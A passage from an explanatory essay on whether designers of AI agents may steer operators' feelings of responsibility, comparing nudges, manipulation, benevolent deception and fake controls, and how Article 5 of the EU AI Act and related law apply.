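These requirements largely correspond to the traditional conditions of knowledge and control. Article 14 does not require the overseer to feel responsible. The requirement about automation bias comes closest to regulating her state of mind, but she can know about the bias and still approve her fifty-first request without reading it. Merely warning her about it could even help to make her a crumple zone, since the company can later point out that she knew the danger. Article 26 of the Act offers some protection by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

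The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which would have started to apply in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products.

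Organisations that provide or use AI systems already have a separate duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Training might teach the employee in the table that the agent can't read scans, but that knowledge wouldn't protect her client's file if her employer had locked the settings.

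## Whether designers may steer operators' feelings

An operator may have enough control to be fairly held responsible and still object to how a designer made her feel responsible. Suppose an email company gives its agent a plainer look and adds a signature box because it wants users to feel that the agent's deletions are their own. It could tell them this or just call the changes a fresh design. Long before AI agents existed, Tognazzini (1993), in *Principles, Techniques, and Ethics of Stage Magic*, asked when a designer's attempt to create an "empowering illusion" becomes trickery.

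### Informing, persuading, nudging, deceiving and manipulating

A designer who wants the operator to read the list of threads the agent plans to delete could *inform* her that deletion is permanent. He could also *persuade* her by arguing that a minute's reading might save a document she needs. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) use "persuasion" narrowly, to mean openly offering someone reasons or incentives and leaving the decision to her.

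If he makes the list open by itself, he *nudges* her. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined this term for any feature of a choice's setting that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. For instance, people in a cafeteria tend to take the food closest to them, so whoever arranges the counter influences what they eat.

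He *deceives* her if he causes her to believe something false, such as that the agent will wait until she has read the list.

*Manipulation* is harder to define. Susser and colleagues argue that it is hidden influence on someone's decision-making. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), their paper, specifies that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Manipulation doesn't require a lie. In one of their examples, someone arguing with a partner subtly mentions an unrelated matter that the partner feels guilty about, to wear down the partner's resolve. An email agent could do something similar. If its designers knew the operator was ashamed of having paid her rent late, they could have it truthfully mention her landlord whenever they wanted her to take more care.

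### Hidden influence or misplaced emotion

Susser and colleagues think hiddenness matters because a person who knows somebody is trying to influence her can take this into account, so the decision remains hers. If she doesn't know, she acts partly on someone else's reasons while believing they are her own. The influence must also be intentional to count as manipulation. A designer manipulates users if he gives the agent Sophie a face to make them feel less responsible, doesn't tell them this and succeeds. If he chooses the face only because he likes it, he hasn't manipulated anyone, even if it has the same effect.

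Sunstein objects that it is unclear what a designer would have to reveal. A government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets doesn't usually explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that it doesn't have to, because people can see what the warnings are for. But the influence would be hidden if officials had really introduced the warnings because the alcohol lobby paid them to move people from smoking to drinking. By this standard, a designer doesn't have to teach operators the psychology of agency, but operators must be able to work out roughly why the design is there.

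The philosopher Robert Noggle has a rival account, which Susser and colleagues describe and reject. He thinks manipulators move people's beliefs away from the truth, their desires away from what they have reason to want, or their emotions away from what suits the situation. On this view, a designer who makes an operator feel guilty about a loss he knows she couldn't have prevented is manipulating her, even if he does it openly.

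Susser and colleagues answer with two stories about a martini lover who ought not to drink. In one, her friends parade martinis in front of her. They are tempting her to make a worse choice, but they haven't manipulated her, because she knows what they are doing. In the other, her friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them, and she decides not to drink. These friends have manipulated her, even though she made a better choice. Susser and colleagues say that a blatant guilt trip, like the parade of martinis, isn't manipulation. It is coercion if the person can't resist it, and otherwise she has simply given in to a bad reason.

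Recognising a guilt trip doesn't always stop the guilt, and a company could do real harm by openly telling operators that every loss is their fault. Whether or not that counts as manipulation, an operator can object separately to a designer hiding his purpose and to his producing a feeling that doesn't fit the facts.

### The case for steering

Defenders of steering can point out that every interface affects people's feelings, even if its designer ignores those effects. In the parts depot, for instance, a robot's face and clothes were enough to change how responsible students felt.

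Critics can accept this, as Susser and colleagues say that nobody is ever free of outside influence. But designers can still avoid influencing people secretly. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig discuss raising users' awareness, giving them tools to intervene, and improving regulation in *Exploring the “Banality” of Deception in Generative AI* (2026). An email company could begin with a settings page that explains why its agent has no face and lets users add one.

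Other people's interests also count in favour of steering. The landlord never agreed to depend on how carefully an operator reads a screen. If a small, unannounced change would make thousands of operators check more carefully, their interest in being told about it may seem trivial compared with the losses it would prevent.

Sunstein allows that hidden manipulation may be justified in extreme cases, such as saving a kidnapping victim. Susser and colleagues agree, but they add that it is still manipulation and does harm that must be weighed against the benefits. Clearing an inbox is rarely an emergency, and the company could often protect third parties directly, for example by preventing the agent from deleting anything permanently. Secret steering is easiest to defend if the possible harm is serious, only the operator can catch it, and telling her about the design would ruin its effect. Telling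 her might not ruin it. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) note in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* that medical placebos can work even when patients know they are taking one.

The argument for steering is more convincing when operators are responsible for an outcome but don't feel it. The operator who ignored an undo button for thirty days and then blamed the agent was mistaken. Giving her more facts might not help, because she already knew the agent could delete something important. A smoker also knows smoking is dangerous, yet may need a picture of a diseased lung to feel it. A vivid reminder could bring the operator's feelings into line with what she already believes. Noggle has no reason to object, since the feeling would suit the situation. Susser and colleagues need not object either, because they accept nudges that work openly and correct weaknesses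 in people's thinking.

However, the designer usually doesn't know who will see a reminder, so the same one will reach both the operator who ignored the undo button and the employee whose employer has locked all the settings.

### Deceiving users for their own good

Some defenders would allow outright deception. Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, call deception benevolent when it is meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes the example that first interested Adar in the subject. In the 1960s, electronic telephone exchanges occasionally misrouted a call. Engineers let the call go through to the wrong number instead of playing an error message, and most callers assumed they had misdialled, hung up and tried again. The article also mentions experiments with rehabilitation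 robots that under-report how much force a patient is using, to help her overcome a learned sense of weakness.

The telephone example should worry anyone who wants operators to feel responsible. Callers blamed themselves for a machine's mistake, and the telephone company kept its reputation. A wrong number wastes only a few seconds, but an AI company could use the same deception to convince operators that they had worded an instruction badly when its agent had failed. The robot's deception is easier to defend because the patient wants to recover and might well approve if she found out, whereas an operator who wants a tidy inbox hasn't asked for help with feeling more responsible.

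Hsu and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which 76% of participants thought a placebo treatment was acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21% thought placebos were never acceptable. The American Medical Association's guidelines still prohibit giving placebos without the patient's informed consent. Doctors also have a professional duty to their patients, whereas a company that sells an agent may profit when its customers blame themselves.

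Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Responsibility and the illusion of control* (2015) considers a more ambitious deception, in which cars take over much of the driving without their owners knowing how little control they have left. If a driver braked too hard, for example, the car might silently soften the braking. The post suggests that owners who thought they were in control would probably feel safer and more responsible, and that the illusion might discourage excessive risk-taking. But it also raises the question of whether the deceivers would come forward if people blamed someone for an accident because she had pressed the "wrong" button.

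### Controls that do nothing

Many offices already have fake controls. The Prindle Institute (2016) reports that 51 of 70 employers in one survey had installed dummy thermostats, which reportedly cut service calls by over 75%. Staff may have felt better for having a dial to turn, but the dial did not change the room's temperature, and the employer had fewer complaints to handle.

Research on social media suggests that fake controls may affect feelings less than experimenters first thought. Hsu and colleagues describe an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues with a slider that supposedly filtered a Twitter feed by popularity but only shuffled the posts. The slider increased satisfaction by about one point on a 7-point scale.

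Hsu and colleagues tested a similar slider on 762 American adults, who browsed a feed for 60 seconds. Some had a working slider, some had a fake one, and some had none. Afterwards, they rated their satisfaction and how much they agreed with statements such as "I felt in control". The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a 7-point scale.

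Only 64 of the 226 people with the fake slider used it. The researchers estimate that using it raised the probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, though their data are barely compatible with no effect. The estimate for the working slider was no higher, so there is no sign that people felt more in control when they really were. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the earlier effect may have been larger because those participants saw only ten posts at a time, and moving even a fake slider gave them more to read.

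*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports a larger set of 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, which also casts doubt on the idea that people easily come to feel in control. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they preferred, unless it actually made that outcome more likely.

Neither group of researchers asked about felt responsibility, and people aren't held responsible for how well a Twitter feed is sorted. Still, if fake controls barely make people feel in charge, they are probably a poor way to make people feel responsible. This weakens the case for fake controls more than the case against them, because a fake control can mislead an operator about what she can prevent even if it hardly changes how she feels.

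### The case against steering

Critics can argue that secretly steering operators' feelings defeats its own purpose. A responsible operator thinks about what she is doing and treats the decision as hers. According to Susser and colleagues, hidden influence makes a person less fully the author of her decisions, which is why people feel like puppets when they discover it. An operator who learns that a company engineered her sense of responsibility has a reason to distrust that feeling, even when she really is responsible.

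A defender could reply that a feeling can prompt someone to think. An uneasy operator who opens the list and reads it is using her judgement more than she otherwise would. This is a good defence of designs that lead people to check while they can still act, but not of designs that only leave them feeling guilty afterwards.

People also find it harder to refuse influence at work. Susser and colleagues imagine a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to stay late. If she argued that customers shop later in summer, or offered overtime pay, the team could still say no. If she threatened to fire them, she would be coercing anyone who had no acceptable alternative, though someone with other job prospects might be able to resist. An employee who has to use an agent to keep her job is in much the same position when her employer tells her to accept responsibility for what it does, so her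 signature may show only that she needs the job.

Employers and platforms can also steer workers without threats. When Uber drivers tried to stop for the day, the app might tell them they were close to an arbitrary total, such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" This exploited people's preoccupation with goals. A company could similarly tell staff that they are three careful reviews away from a perfect week.

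Defenders can point out that employers don't normally need consent for each safety measure. A hospital can require surgeons to use a checklist even if they dislike it, because patients' lives matter more than the surgeons' preferences. The same reasoning justifies requiring staff to read a preview before an agent acts, but not secretly influencing their feelings, which most people would not expect to be part of the job. An employer who wants to influence those feelings could explain the design to staff, ask for their views before introducing it, and let them object without penalty.

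False feelings of control might also encourage people to take risks. Hsu and colleagues cite research in which people given more detailed control over their personal information chose to share more of it. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes fake social media controls that increased both feelings of control and trust in the system. An operator who wrongly believes she can veto every payment may let her agent make larger ones.

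The argument for the deceptive car implies the opposite, that people who feel in control will take more care. Both predictions could be right, because people are more inclined to take risks when they think "I can stop it" and less inclined when they think "I will have to answer for it." A fake control could make them think both. Without an experiment on people who use agents, it is hard to say which thought would affect their behavior more.

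Another objection is that a company that deploys or sells the agent may benefit from shifting guilt onto its staff or customers, who then become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Defenders can reply that a design isn't wrong just because a company profits from it. Adar and colleagues define benevolent deception as benefiting the developer as well as the user, and a company that sells smoke alarms profits from making people safer. But suspicion is reasonable if a company makes operators feel guiltier without giving them more power. The company could show good faith by pairing each demand for responsibility with something operators can use, such as time to review the plan or the right to refuse it.

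### Four designs compared

The complaint about misplaced feelings raises the question of accuracy, the complaint about hidden purposes raises the question of disclosure, and the suspicion about motives raises the question of who benefits. These questions give different answers for four possible designs:

| Design | Would the feeling be accurate? | Would it survive disclosure? | Who benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
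| Preview of who will be affected | Usually, if it is complete and she can still change the plan | Probably | The people affected, and the operator |
| Typed acceptance of responsibility | Only if she has enough control | It depends on the company's real purpose | Mainly the company, unless she also gains some power |
| Agent that speaks in her voice | Often not, unless she chose or approved the words | The feeling might, but her approval might not | The company, and possibly the operator |
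| Approval button with no effect | No | No | Mainly the company |

The preview is the easiest to defend. Before acting, the agent might report that its plan will cancel bookings for six people, two of whom travel tomorrow. This message would probably work just as well if the designer told the operator that it was there to make her think about those people. But he could still mislead her with true information, for instance by putting a photograph of a crying child beside every cancellation, however trivial. He might also add that 90% of users check the list. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar message from the state of Minnesota, which told its citizens that 90% of them paid their taxes. They think it was plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state presented it, because its purpose may have been hidden. A preview also needs a working cancel button so that the operator can stop the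 plan.

An operator who types "I accept responsibility" can see what she is agreeing to, but she may be wrong about why the company asks her to type it. If she thinks the box is there to make her careful, then learns that the company wanted evidence to use against her, she is like the smokers who find out about the alcohol lobby. The trials of sign-offs and oaths did not show that signing makes people feel more responsible, so the box may mainly produce a legal record. The wording also matters, because "I have checked the recipients" describes something she can do, whereas "I accept responsibility for everything the agent does" also covers flaws that the company has hidden from her.

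Disclosure protects operators less when the agent speaks in their own voice. The experiments with avatars suggest that hearing her own voice could make an operator feel that the words are hers even if she didn't choose them, and knowing how this effect works might not prevent it.

She may value a clone that sounds natural to her customers and take more care over what it is allowed to say. But the company also gains if she hesitates to complain about a promise she seems to have made herself. Letting her approve the words first would make her feeling of responsibility more accurate, but it would not protect the person on the other end of the call, who may believe she is the one speaking.

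The approval button with no effect is the hardest to defend. It is meant to make the user feel answerable for a decision she never made, whereas an anxious user might welcome a fake button that calmed her down. If the user found out that her approval had no effect, she would have no reason to keep feeling answerable. The company's log might also show that she approved the deletion of the lease, and neither she nor her landlord would know that the record was meaningless. The designer could avoid these problems by making the button work and giving her enough time and information to use it.

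### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European law prohibits some kinds of manipulation by AI. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the ban in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
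- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The European Commission's *Recital 29* explains that significant harm includes sufficiently important damage to people's physical or psychological health or their financial interests. The guidelines call for a narrow reading of the prohibitions, partly because violations carry the Act's highest fines. For companies, these can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that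 the ban applies to organisations that deploy AI systems as well as those that provide them, so it can cover an employer.

Most designs for felt responsibility would probably fall outside the ban. An honest preview helps people make an informed decision, and people can see what a signature box requires of them. The operator whose agent uses her voice knows about the clone, although the ban could apply if the clone deceived somebody on the phone into handing over their savings. Many of these designs also change how people feel without leading them into a harmful decision. Ordinary guilt over a lost file is unlikely to count as significant harm, though serious psychological illness caused by a design might.

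The fake approval button is the most likely of the four to break the rule, because it is deceptive. Suppose an operator lets an agent invest her savings only because she believes she can veto every trade, and the agent loses them. All four conditions could then hold, although the company might argue that the button was ordinary software and not a technique used by the AI system. If the same button only leads to the loss of a few newsletters, the harm is too small. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 must be assessed case by case and that the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

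Article 5 also prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation. Simply depending on a job probably doesn't count as such a vulnerability. The article also prohibits using AI to infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so an employer normally couldn't have an AI system study workers' faces to see whether a new design had made them feel guilty.

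Courts and regulators have had little chance to clarify these rules. The prohibitions took effect in February 2025, but according to the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the rules on enforcing them applied only from August 2026. Most of the member states at a consultation saw no need to change the list of prohibitions yet, partly because there was little practical experience with it. Lawmakers have since extended the list, but the new ban, described in the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), concerns sexual images and child abuse material, not the design of agents.

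A design that Article 5 allows may still break other laws, and the guidelines mention data protection, consumer protection and employment law. Hsu and colleagues explain that the US Federal Trade Commission treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. An approval button that does nothing would seem to qualify as deceptive if a company sold the agent to the public. An employee whose firm bought the agent is not the seller's customer, so she would probably have to rely on employment law instead.
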